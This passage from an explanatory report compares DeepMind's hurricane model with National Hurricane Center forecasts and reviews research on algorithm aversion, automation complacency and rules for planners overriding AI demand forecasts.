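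The table shows the average errors Cangialosi and colleagues published, with the Center's official human forecast first and DeepMind's second. A nautical mile is 1.85 km.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic position (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific position (nautical miles) | Atlantic wind (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
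| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the Center did. In the Atlantic, its errors were 15–18% smaller from one to three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues call its lead there slight. In the eastern Pacific, its lead was largest at four and five days. On wind speed, the two were close in the Atlantic, but the human forecasters were better at every range in the eastern Pacific.

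The decimal places in these figures overstate their certainty. The five-day Atlantic averages come from 59 forecasts of no more than about 11 named storms, and many of the forecasts were made six hours apart for the same storm. In September, according to Local 10, Google also updated the part of the model that tracks hurricanes, so the averages mix two versions.

The live results were also more modest than the back-test. Across both oceans, DeepMind's five-day forecasts were about 42 km closer to the storm than those of ECMWF's main physics-based model, and nearly all of that advantage came from the Pacific. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different storms and the live comparison used a single ECMWF run instead of the ensemble. Still, an organisation shouldn't plan on getting the full improvement seen in a back-test when it uses the forecasts live.

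Human forecasters at the National Hurricane Center did better than the models in some of the most dangerous cases, when a storm intensifies rapidly, meaning its winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) scores forecasts of rapid intensification by dividing correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. On the 2025 storms that intensified rapidly, the Center scored higher than every model it compared, including DeepMind's. A company that switched to an AI forecast because of its lower average error could lose this kind of skill without noticing.

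Forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions while they wrote the official forecast, so the table compares the model with people who were partly using it. The difference also doesn't measure the forecast value added by overriding DeepMind, because the forecasters worked from many models rather than a single baseline.

### How forecasters used the model for Melissa

The National Hurricane Center publishes a written explanation with each forecast, so readers can see how much weight its forecasters gave the AI. For most of the season, forecasters had little evidence of how accurate DeepMind's model was. Norcross, in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, recalls that neither the Center nor outside forecasters knew how far to rely on it. By late October, when Hurricane Melissa was drifting slowly south of Jamaica, they had most of a season's results to judge it by.

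On the morning of 23 October, models variously predicted that Tropical Storm Melissa would pass south of Jamaica, over it or north of it. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 9* (2025), the forecaster put the official track between DeepMind's track and the Center's corrected consensus, which combines several models according to their past performance. By the afternoon, DeepMind's track had jumped from the north-east side of the range of predictions to the south-west side. In the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), the forecaster moved the official track only slightly and again blended DeepMind's track with the corrected consensus.

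Forecasters followed the AI more closely on wind speed. Melissa's winds were only 40 knots that afternoon, but all 50 of DeepMind's scenarios had it becoming a major hurricane, and the official forecast predicted Category 4. A day later, most scenarios reached Category 5, the highest. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025) raised the predicted peak to 135 knots, just short of Category 5.

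By 11:00 on 25 October, about 40 of the 50 scenarios reached Category 5. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), the forecaster favoured the AI models' track because those models had been the best guides to storm tracks that season. But he wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". The Center forecast a Category 5 landfall soon afterwards, almost three days before Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots.

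The delay probably made little difference to preparations, because in the same discussion forecasters predicted landfall at the top of Category 4 and told people in Jamaica to complete all preparations that day. As with the extra cases for the concert, people could take the right action without first settling the forecast.

Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as the Center's or slightly better. But the Center's forecasters, who used the AI without simply copying it, had smaller wind speed errors than every model, including DeepMind's, up to four days ahead. One storm is weak evidence, and Hogsett warns against judging a model by a single success or failure.

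The written record also helps in checking later accounts. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa's historic…* (2026) puts the model's confidence in a Category 5 landfall at nearly 100% three days ahead. The National Hurricane Center's count at about that time was 40 of 50 scenarios. The two figures may come from different runs, but only the Center's count was recorded before the outcome.

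### The 2026 season

In February 2026, Hogsett still described the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model. That was true over several seasons, but DeepMind's model had forecast only one of them, and in that season its track forecasts were better than the official ones at most ranges. The National Hurricane Center has since given the model a more regular role. Its *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists the model among six members of a simple average that forecasters use for storm tracks. The average needs only two members, so it still works if DeepMind's forecast is late or the Center removes it. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from the Colorado State group, described work in April to add the model to the corrected consensus as well.

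The model's advantage in forecasting storm tracks has continued. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports unofficial figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the Center's. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the Center's, and the corrected consensus was the most accurate on wind speed.

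In October, the physics-based models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. According to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026), three days ahead the model also predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles predicted it at least a day too late. That analysis came from a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the Center. Lowry adds that DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate than the Center's over the whole season.

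The Atlantic evidence for 2026 is thin. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there, and Isaias was the only hurricane. The Pacific was much busier, so a good deal of the evidence comes from there.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, shows why average error may not be enough to choose a forecast. DeepMind's track was the most accurate overall, but it jumped from one run to the next. The Center moved its track steadily east, and Franklin thought the Center had settled on the right path sooner. The Center deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials can't keep reversing an evacuation. A planner faces a milder version of this problem if Saturday's forecast goes from 1,000 to 1,200 and then down to 1,050 while staff are waiting to hear their shifts.

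### The European centre's two systems

ECMWF runs an AI model beside its physics-based one. In 2025, according to Local 10, the AI model was better at predicting where hurricanes would go but had no skill in predicting their strength. One likely reason is that it was trained on coarse reconstructions of past weather, in which intense storms look weaker than they were. DeepMind avoided the problem by also training its model on recorded hurricane winds.

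The physics-based European model was also poor at predicting strength. At 48 hours, its average error for Atlantic winds was 24.3 knots, worse than the crude benchmark's 22.9. Comparing the two European systems only with each other would not have shown this. An organisation that runs two methods side by side without a simple benchmark can choose the better one without realising that both are poor.

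In August 2026, ECMWF added a correction that cut the AI model's wind errors to about a third of their previous size in back-tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies to the model's single run but not yet to its ensemble, which professional forecasters rely on more. The corrected model is in effect a new one, so it still needs to be tested on live storms.

ECMWF also uses measures other than average error. For Melissa, it compared each ensemble's forecast of where and when the storm would cross 18°N, roughly the latitude of Jamaica, with what happened. A warehouse could likewise count how often each forecast would have led it to send the wrong number of vans.

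### Deciding when to switch

An organisation should write down its exit criteria, the conditions for moving to the next stage or stopping, before it sees any results. If two methods are equally accurate, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. A team that tests after each tenth of the data and stops as soon as the result is significant will wrongly find one about 19% of the time. The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the run and test once at the end. A team that needs to check earlier can use a stricter threshold at each check. In either case, the team should be free to stop at once if the new forecast is doing serious harm.

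For the warehouse, the criteria for leaving the shadow run might be as follows:

- The run covers ten sites for 140 days, with no change to the model's version.
- The AI forecast arrives before the order deadline on at least 99% of days.
- The orders it would have produced cost less on average than the old method's, counting €3 for a missing case and €1 for a surplus one.
- On 70 replayed events, planners who start from the AI forecast do no worse than those who start from the old one.
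- When there is no news, the forecast for a given Saturday changes by less than an agreed amount from day to day.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment. The Center's two-thirds rule for availability suits a comparison of many models, but a warehouse that depends on one forecast needs it nearly every day. If the AI forecasts groceries better than the existing method but flowers worse, the company can switch only the groceries. If it found that split in the results, it should confirm it on new data.

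The company also needs criteria for returning to the old method. It might switch back if the AI forecast misses two deadlines in a week, or if orders based on it cost 5% more over four weeks than the old method's would have. The second rule works only if the company keeps running the old method, which can be much more expensive than running the AI. The US weather agency NOAA, for example, estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based one.

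It may not be possible to drop the old system, because the AI forecast may depend on it. DeepMind's hurricane model starts each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that ECMWF's physics-based system produces. A company's AI forecast may similarly use sales data that the old planning software cleans each night, so the data team should check for this before anyone turns that software off.

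## Experiments on distrust and complacency

The value of a deployed AI forecast depends on how planners use it. Appropriate reliance means that planners follow the forecast when it is better than their own estimate and depart from it when they know something important that it leaves out.

A planner can be both too distrustful and too complacent in the same week. Suppose a planner reviews 100 forecasts and has useful private information about ten of them, but overrides 15, only three of which are among the ten. The planner has changed 12 forecasts for no good reason and missed seven of the ten that needed changing, even though the override rate of 15% is close to the ideal of 10%.

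The planner could have made the 12 needless changes out of algorithm aversion, after the model made a bad error the week before. Automation complacency could explain the seven omissions, which were on products where the model hasn't missed for months. If a manager persuaded this planner to trust the model more, the planner might stop making the three useful changes as well as the needless ones.

In most of the best-known experiments on reliance, participants had no information that the model lacked, so ignoring the model was usually a mistake. These experiments can therefore measure distrust, but not whether people override a forecast at the right times.

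### After people see a model err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which introduced the term, reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants played the role of a business school admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates. In the other two, participants ranked US states by number of departing air passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

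In most of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see the results of the model's predictions, a person's predictions, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or the person's would determine their bonus in the next round. The person's predictions were the participant's own in four experiments and someone else's in the fifth.

The model was more accurate than people every time, with people's average errors 15–29% larger in the student task and 90–97% larger in the passenger task. But in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model outperform the person, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing a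 person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from people in experiments on estimation and forecasting. The earlier experiments don't show that people generally avoid algorithms, although Logg, Minson and Moore note that others have cited them that way. Planners may therefore trust a new AI forecast at first and stop trusting it after its first conspicuous miss.

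People don't always judge machines more harshly than humans either. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical records of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or dice. A better record raised expectations most for the human, less for the AI and least for the dice. Participants then learned whether they had judged the records well or badly, and chose between AI and human predictions for a final round. Whether the feedback was good or bad made no significant difference to their choice. This result limits how widely the 2015 experiments apply but doesn't contradict them, because the feedback was about participants' own judgments, and a list of successes and failures can't show that a forecast was wildly wrong.

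### A small right to change the forecast

People are much more willing to use a model if they can change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to choose between using a model and relying only on themselves before making 20 predictions. They told all participants the model's average error. The table shows the share who chose the model.

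| Task | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to half the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| States' air passengers | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Students' test scores, second sample | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | Not tested |

Participants wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly cared how much. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only about 5 on average. Allowing small changes improved accuracy mainly because more people used the model's forecasts as a starting point, not because people spotted the model's mistakes. In the air-passenger task, people who could rewrite half of the forecasts did no better than those who could change none.

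In a fourth experiment, participants made ten forecasts, saw how they had done and chose a method for the next ten. Those who had been able to adjust the model kept more confidence in it after it made mistakes and were more willing to keep using it. Limited adjustment also led to better results over time than unlimited adjustment.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. Again, people chose the model more often when they could adjust it. The finding therefore seems reliable for people who have no information beyond what the model uses.

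A tight limit on adjustments reassures a sceptical planner but stops an informed one from using most of what they know. If the planner may change the forecast of 1,000 cases by only 5%, the highest possible figure for the concert Saturday is 1,050, when the mean is 1,210. Many planners can already change their forecasts, so the experiments are most relevant to a company that is considering removing that right.

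### A retailer changes to an AI forecast

In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence closest to operational planning. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. In the experiments, they told participants whether a forecast came from AI or a conventional model, and compared reactions to poor and improving performance.

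People generally adjusted in a sensible direction, lowering a system's forecasts if its earlier ones had been too high and raising them if they had been too low. They also made smaller adjustments as a system improved. Results from the laboratory and the retailer differed on one point, according to the article by McKinley, Brau and Aloysius in the *Journal of Operations Management*.

| Effect on the size of adjustments | Laboratory | Retailer |
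|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts attract larger adjustments in general | No significant effect | Yes |
| Adjustments depend on the forecast's performance | Yes | Yes |
| Poor performance provokes a stronger reaction if the forecast comes from AI | Yes | Yes |

In a laboratory, researchers can change only the label on a forecast. At the retailer, the forecasts changed too, and planners lost a familiar system. They may have made larger adjustments because the new system was unfamiliar or its forecasts had different faults, rather than because it used AI. The stronger reaction to poor AI forecasts appeared in both settings, so there is better evidence for it than for a general distrust of AI.

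Aloysius attributes the stronger reaction to high expectations, since people who expect more of AI are more disappointed when it performs badly. Whether their reaction does harm depends on how persistent the errors are. Suppose a planner corrects each forecast by a fraction *k* of the previous error. If the correlation between one error and the next is ρ, the correction multiplies the variance of the error by

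1 + *k*² − 2*k*ρ

The correction helps only if *k* is less than 2ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, correcting 30% of the last error reduces the variance by 3%, but correcting 60% increases it by 12%. A planner whose corrections slightly improved the old forecast can therefore make the new one worse by reacting twice as strongly to AI errors.

### Advice that makes extra work

Planners may also ignore an algorithm for reasons unrelated to trust. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi describes a field experiment at a company that operates drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Each week, an algorithm used past sales to choose the products for each machine. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), the algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers didn't follow it.

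Kawaguchi also tested whether workers would follow the algorithm more often if it used their own forecasts as an input, and found that they did, but only slightly. The experiment was a field test of an idea similar to Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's, in which people supply what they know and the algorithm makes the forecast. The result suggests that any benefit from this method will come mainly from better information rather than greater willingness to comply.

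In an earlier summary, HKUST (2022) reported that the workers gave the extra work as their main reason for not following the advice, even though they had an incentive to increase sales. Restocking a machine with different drinks takes time, so a worker could believe the algorithm and still decide that the change wasn't worth the trouble. A warehouse would have the same problem if a more accurate forecast required its planners to rewrite the roster every day, and explaining the model to them wouldn't help.

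### Why people stop checking

The retailer's planners adjusted less as the forecasts improved. They may have been relying on the system appropriately and no longer reacting to random errors, or becoming complacent and no longer reading their messages. A company can distinguish the two by looking separately at ordinary days and days with events such as concerts and strikes. As the model improves, adjustments should shrink on ordinary days, but not on days with events unless the model has begun to account for them.

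Research on cockpit automation helps explain how checking declines. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and monitor an automated system that handled engine faults. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it alternated between high and low. They detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. A planner who reviews hundreds of usually accurate forecasts while answering calls from suppliers works under conditions like those in which participants missed more failures.

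Checking forecasts is also worth less when failures are rare. Suppose a check takes €2 of a planner's time and saves €100 if the forecast is badly wrong. If 5% of forecasts are badly wrong, checking saves an average of €5 per forecast. If the model improves and only 1% are badly wrong, checking saves an average of €1, which is less than the €2 it costs to check each forecast.

Checking less is therefore often the right response to a better model. It becomes complacency when the planner relies on the model's average accuracy to judge its forecast for an unusual day. The forecast for the concert Saturday has a 70% chance of being far too low, however accurate the model has been all year. A planner who has stopped reading the council's notices won't know that this Saturday is different.

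Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes the same trade-off with a model of a recruiter who has to decide whether each candidate is suitable. The AI gives a signal, from which the recruiter works out how likely the AI's verdict is to be wrong. A careful check always reveals the right answer but costs *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter checks only if the probability of an error is greater than *C*. If half of the candidates are suitable and *C* is 0.1, Dell’Acqua's formulas imply the following:

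| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter checks | Accuracy of the recruiter with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |

The better AI leads to slightly worse decisions because the recruiter checks about half as many candidates. The recruiter is still better off because the effort saved is worth more to them than the accuracy lost. An employer who suffers heavily from each mistake may not be better off. The effect on decisions reverses if the AI becomes accurate enough, and a perfect AI needs no checking.

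### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested this prediction with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew which candidates met the standard. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it and earned a bonus for accuracy.

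Recruiters with a 75%-accurate AI made better assessments than those with an 85%-accurate one. They also spent more time on each application and were less likely to follow the recommendation. The difference in the recruiters' accuracy was statistically significant when Dell'Acqua took their confidence into account, but not when he only counted right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with either AI did better on average than those with none. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a better AI can make people less careful, but not that they would be better off without AI.

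Recruiters with the perfect AI sometimes made the opposite mistake and overruled it, although they knew it was perfect. They still made the best decisions overall. Experienced recruiters' independence helped them with the 75% AI, where they accounted for most of the benefit, but hurt them with the perfect AI, where they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

Screening résumés differs from operational planning. The recruiters could find more information by clicking on a section of the application, but a planner may have to telephone a supplier or notice a poster in the street. The recruiters also made yes-or-no decisions and got no feedback on the 32 applications that counted, whereas planners work with the same products for years and see what sells.

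The result is also a poor argument for giving planners a worse model. The recruiters had to make a decision on every application, but a retailer with tens of thousands of SKUs acts on most forecasts without anyone reviewing them. If a planner can review only 50 of 1,000 forecasts, a less accurate model might lead the planner to review those 50 more carefully, but it would make the other 950 worse.

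*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a study of bakeries, a setting closer to operational planning, in which AI support for next-day sales forecasts improved accuracy and reduced waste but lowered overall sales. Sales may have fallen because staff baked the number forecast without adding enough reserve for busy days. That would be a form of complacency, but the sales figures alone can't establish it. A bakery might also choose to sell slightly less in exchange for much less waste.

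### Losing the skill to override

A planner who accepts the model's forecasts for years may lose the ability to judge them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the exceptions, which are the hardest part, and takes away the practice that prepared them to handle those exceptions.

There is some evidence from medicine that using AI can erode people's own skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or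 workload could explain part of the fall. The result also may not apply to forecasting, because spotting a growth on a screen is very different from judging how a concert will affect grocery sales.

The loss of junior jobs is the clearest sign of a risk in planning. *AI drives supply chain headcount down* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 303 supply chain leaders whose organisations already used AI. Nearly half of the supply chains had cut staff over the past two years, by an average of 10.5%, mainly because of AI. Two-thirds of the leaders said the cuts were concentrated at entry level.

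The survey counts jobs but doesn't measure skill. If planners learn what a normal Saturday looks like by handling hundreds of them, a company that automates that work and stops hiring juniors will eventually have fewer people who can recognise an abnormal one. Gartner's highest-performing supply chains gave entry-level staff less repetitive work and more consequential decisions. That may be a good way to train them, or it may just be easier for companies that are already successful.

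### Explanations and accuracy figures

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. If outcomes are normally distributed, a random person who received a remedy would show less aversion than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the remedies had no effect. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations. But reducing aversion helps only when people trust the algorithm less than they should, so these figures don't show whether the remedies would help a planner who has heard about a concert that the algorithm doesn't account for.

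Explaining the model has been a poor remedy for distrust in experiments where participants had nothing to add to its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants how temperature, time of day and other factors affected predicted bike rentals. This had no significant effect on how many people chose the model.

In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) tested a more detailed explanation with 230 online workers, who reviewed 14-day sales forecasts for Walmart food products. One group saw only the forecast. Another also saw its components: the general level of sales and the effects of the day of the week, the time of year and special events. A third group could edit the components as well. An error of 1.00 in the table means a participant was as accurate as the unchanged model.

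| What participants saw | Forecasts they changed | Average error relative to the model | Standard deviation of that error | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 5.13 |
| Forecast and components | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 | 4.74 |
| Editable components | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 | 4.31 |

Seeing the components led people to change the forecast less, but it did not make their forecasts significantly more accurate. Editing the components gave the most erratic results, because redrawing a single line could change every day of the forecast. Participants were happiest with the screen that gave no explanation.

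Feddersen calls the experiment a worst case. Participants had no outside information, and the bonus encouraged them to make changes anyway. They did improve one product's forecast, which was visibly too low. The task without explanations paid better per hour, so it may have attracted more experienced workers.

Explanations seem more useful when people have private information. In an online experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, showing such people the algorithm's inputs reduced their errors. Showing planners the components of a forecast could help in a similar way. One of Feddersen's screens showed that the model had added 43 units for Memorial Day, which would tell a planner not to adjust for the holiday again. His experiment did not test this, because participants had no private information that they could double-count.

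Showing users accuracy figures has also had mixed results. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment rightly followed a more accurate AI more often, but they also checked its recommendations less. An average can hide large errors on event days, so showing accuracy separately for ordinary days and past events would be more useful.

People also use an algorithm more when it is labelled as "learning", according to *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five studies in which 1,167 people did financial or healthcare tasks. This fits the behaviour of the retailer's planners, who adjusted less as performance improved. However, the label can raise trust whether or not the model is improving, and a model that retrains every week may still have learned nothing about concerts.

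### Forecasting first and planted errors

Planners could enter their own forecast before they see the model's. In the 2018 experiments on students' test scores, people who saw the model's forecasts and could use them freely gave forecasts that differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average. For people who didn't see the model's forecasts, the difference was about 19. People evidently move their forecasts closer to one they have seen. That helped in the experiment because the model was more accurate than the participants. Nobody who could use it freely had an average error above 28 percentiles.

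The same pull toward the algorithm's forecast would keep a planner who knows about the concert from adjusting enough. Making a forecast before seeing the algorithm's would help protect against this, but the extra work is wasted on ordinary days. A company could ask for an independent estimate only when the planner has news, or, as Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed, ask only how much the event will add.

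Software can also withhold its recommendation when it is least certain, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggested. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggests that this would do little harm. But the software would still show its recommendation for the Saturday of the concert, because the model has no data on the concert and its estimated uncertainty would be no higher than usual.

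Planted errors are meant to keep people alert. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage for this purpose. A warehouse could occasionally show planners a forecast of 100 cases instead of 1,000 and see who notices, as long as the software keeps the false number out of the orders. The evidence for doing this in forecasting is indirect. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked harder when they knew that their AI was often wrong, and the people in the flight simulation missed fewer failures when reliability varied.

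But people react more strongly to a poor forecast when it comes from AI, so planted errors could replace complacency with aversion unless planners learn afterwards which errors were planted. Planners could also catch every planted error that is as obvious as a forecast of 100 cases and still miss a forecast of 1,000 that looks normal for a Saturday but doesn't account for a concert that day.

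## Rules and training for overriding

To correct a forecast that looks normal but leaves out the concert, the planner has to start with the event and then work out its effect on the forecast. The questions below follow that order, and the planner can stop as soon as an answer rules out an override.

1. Is there a specific event, with a date and a place?
2. Does the model already account for it?
3. How reliable is the source?
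4. Which way will the event move demand, how far and for how long?
5. Is the effect large enough to change an order, a roster or a route?
6. Who has to approve the override, and when does it expire?

The evidence for these steps is very uneven. No trial seems to have compared planners who followed such a list with others at the same company who didn't.

### A record for the concert

On Thursday morning, the planner works through the questions for Saturday's concert. The model uses past sales, prices, promotions and public holidays, so it doesn't account for concerts. The shops haven't placed larger advance orders that might already have raised the baseline forecast. The organiser has confirmed in writing that 6,000 people have tickets, and the only real doubt is the weather.

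The planner assumes that one ticket holder in four will buy something in the town's shops, and that five such shoppers buy one case between them:

6,000 × ¼ ÷ 5 = 300 cases

Both assumptions are guesses, but writing them down lets someone correct them later.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Open-air concert, Saturday evening, first at this site |
| Reason code | Local event |
| In the model? | No. Advance orders checked and normal |
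| Source | Organiser's written confirmation, Wednesday |
| Chance of going ahead | 70% |
| Effect if it does | +300 cases, Saturday only |
| Baseline forecast | 1,000 cases, Thursday 06:00 |
| Override | +210 cases, giving 1,210 |
| Quantity to send | 1,300 cases, since a shortage costs more than a surplus |
| Made by | Warehouse planner, Thursday 10:00 |
| Approval | Not needed: at most €300 lost if the concert is cancelled |
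| Next check | Friday 13:00, an hour before the order closes |
| Expires | Saturday, when the shops close |
| Outcome | Concert went ahead; 1,240 cases sold, with stock left in every shop |
| Forecast value added | 240 − 30 = 210 cases |

The record stores the override as an addition rather than a new total. If the model lowers its forecast to 960 on Friday, the overridden forecast becomes 1,170. With a fixed total of 1,210, the planner's addition would grow from 210 cases to 250 without anyone deciding to increase it. The expiry time stops the addition from applying to the following Saturday, when it would leave the shops with about 210 cases too many.

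A reason code is a category that lets a company total the results of overrides by cause. Six or seven codes are probably enough, such as local event, changed promotion, transport disruption, competitor's action, supply problem and suspected model fault. "Safety margin" shouldn't be among them, because a margin belongs in the order rather than the forecast. A code can't replace a description of the event, because a planner in a hurry may pick whichever code gets the change through.

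### Requiring a named event

The most direct evidence for a rule that asks planners to explain their changes is a laboratory study, Paul Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). People made fewer needless changes when they had to explicitly request a change to the statistical forecast and give a reason for it. Company records add support because they show planners reacting to random swings in sales. Together, this evidence moderately supports the rule, although nobody has tested it on working planners.

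Advice seems to have less effect when it comes without a required step. In *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (2011), Goodwin and colleagues advised one group of forecasters to adjust the forecasts for promotions and leave other periods alone. Sroginis cites the experiment as evidence that people often ignore such guidance.

A planner can also name an event that has no effect on demand. At the British retailer that Sroginis studied, planners could mark weeks as special events in the forecasting model. They identified some important events, but they marked too many and were inconsistent. The marks didn't improve accuracy until Sroginis removed the spurious ones. Planners should therefore list an event on the form only if a colleague could check it and there is evidence that it will affect demand.

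### Separating evidence from enthusiasm

Sroginis tested whether sorting information by type helps people judge it. In her online experiment, 188 people, mostly recruited through a crowd-working site, forecast sales of grocery products during a promotion. They read statements about each campaign and could tick the ones they found useful. Each statement about the campaign itself corresponded to a rise or fall in sales of about 10% on average. Market research findings and expressions of enthusiasm, such as a marketing director's claim to "smell success already", had no predictive value.

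Half of the participants saw all the statements in one block. The others had to open them under three headings: promotions, marketing research and other. Sroginis also varied the model. One version ignored promotions, so participants needed to raise its forecast by about 50% on average. The other already included the promotion's usual effect and needed no change on average. The last column of the table shows how much participants' changes reduced the model's error, so a negative figure means they increased it.

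| Model and presentation | Average change needed | Average change made | Irrelevant statements ticked | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions ignored, one block | +50% | +32% | 56% | 31% |
| Promotions ignored, sorted | +50% | +22% | 34% | 26% |
| Promotions included, one block | 0% | +11% | 48% | −95% |
| Promotions included, sorted | 0% | +3% | 38% | −56% |

Sorting the statements made people tick fewer irrelevant ones and make smaller changes, and their accuracy varied less. It didn't significantly improve average accuracy with either model. When the model ignored promotions, people were already changing the forecast too little, and sorting made them change it even less. Sorting therefore seems to make people more cautious in general, which helps only if they would otherwise have overreacted.

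Whether the model already accounted for promotions made a much bigger difference. People improved the forecasts that ignored promotions but made those that included them much worse, even though they had read in the instructions that these forecasts were already optimal. This is a good reason to check whether the model already accounts for an event before estimating its effect.

Sorting statements is only part of what forecasters call decomposition, which means breaking a problem into pieces, solving each and combining the answers. Sroginis's participants still entered a single overall change. A planner could instead estimate each cause separately. If the concert adds 210 cases to Saturday's sales and roadworks cut them by 60, the total change is +150. The planner should then check whether the roadworks would also keep people away from the concert, because if so, the two effects can't simply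 be added.

An earlier experiment, *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information*, found that a decision aid that broke the judgment into parts helped people adjust forecasts for events. Unexpectedly, it was no more helpful when they had the most information to consider. The case for separate estimates is reasonable, but it rests on laboratory tasks. Separate entries also make an override easier to check, whether or not they make it more accurate.

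### Availability targets and upward changes

In an experiment on product-availability targets, Fahimnia and colleagues assigned participants to six groups, which differed in the target they saw and in the product's shelf life, either nine months or one day. Each person made four forecasts, two of them for promotion weeks, and received 30 weeks of sales data for each. The researchers told participants to forecast the most likely demand and paid them up to $10 extra for accuracy. The group sizes add up to 368 people, more than the 313 given in the study's introduction.

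The table shows how far the average forecast was above or below a benchmark calculated from past sales.

| Availability target shown | Nine-month product, ordinary week | Nine-month product, promotion | One-day product, ordinary week | One-day product, promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −4.6% |
| 98.5% | +3.4% | +7.2% | +5.1% | +5.9% |
| 85% | −3.9% | −2.9% | +2.0% | −5.4% |

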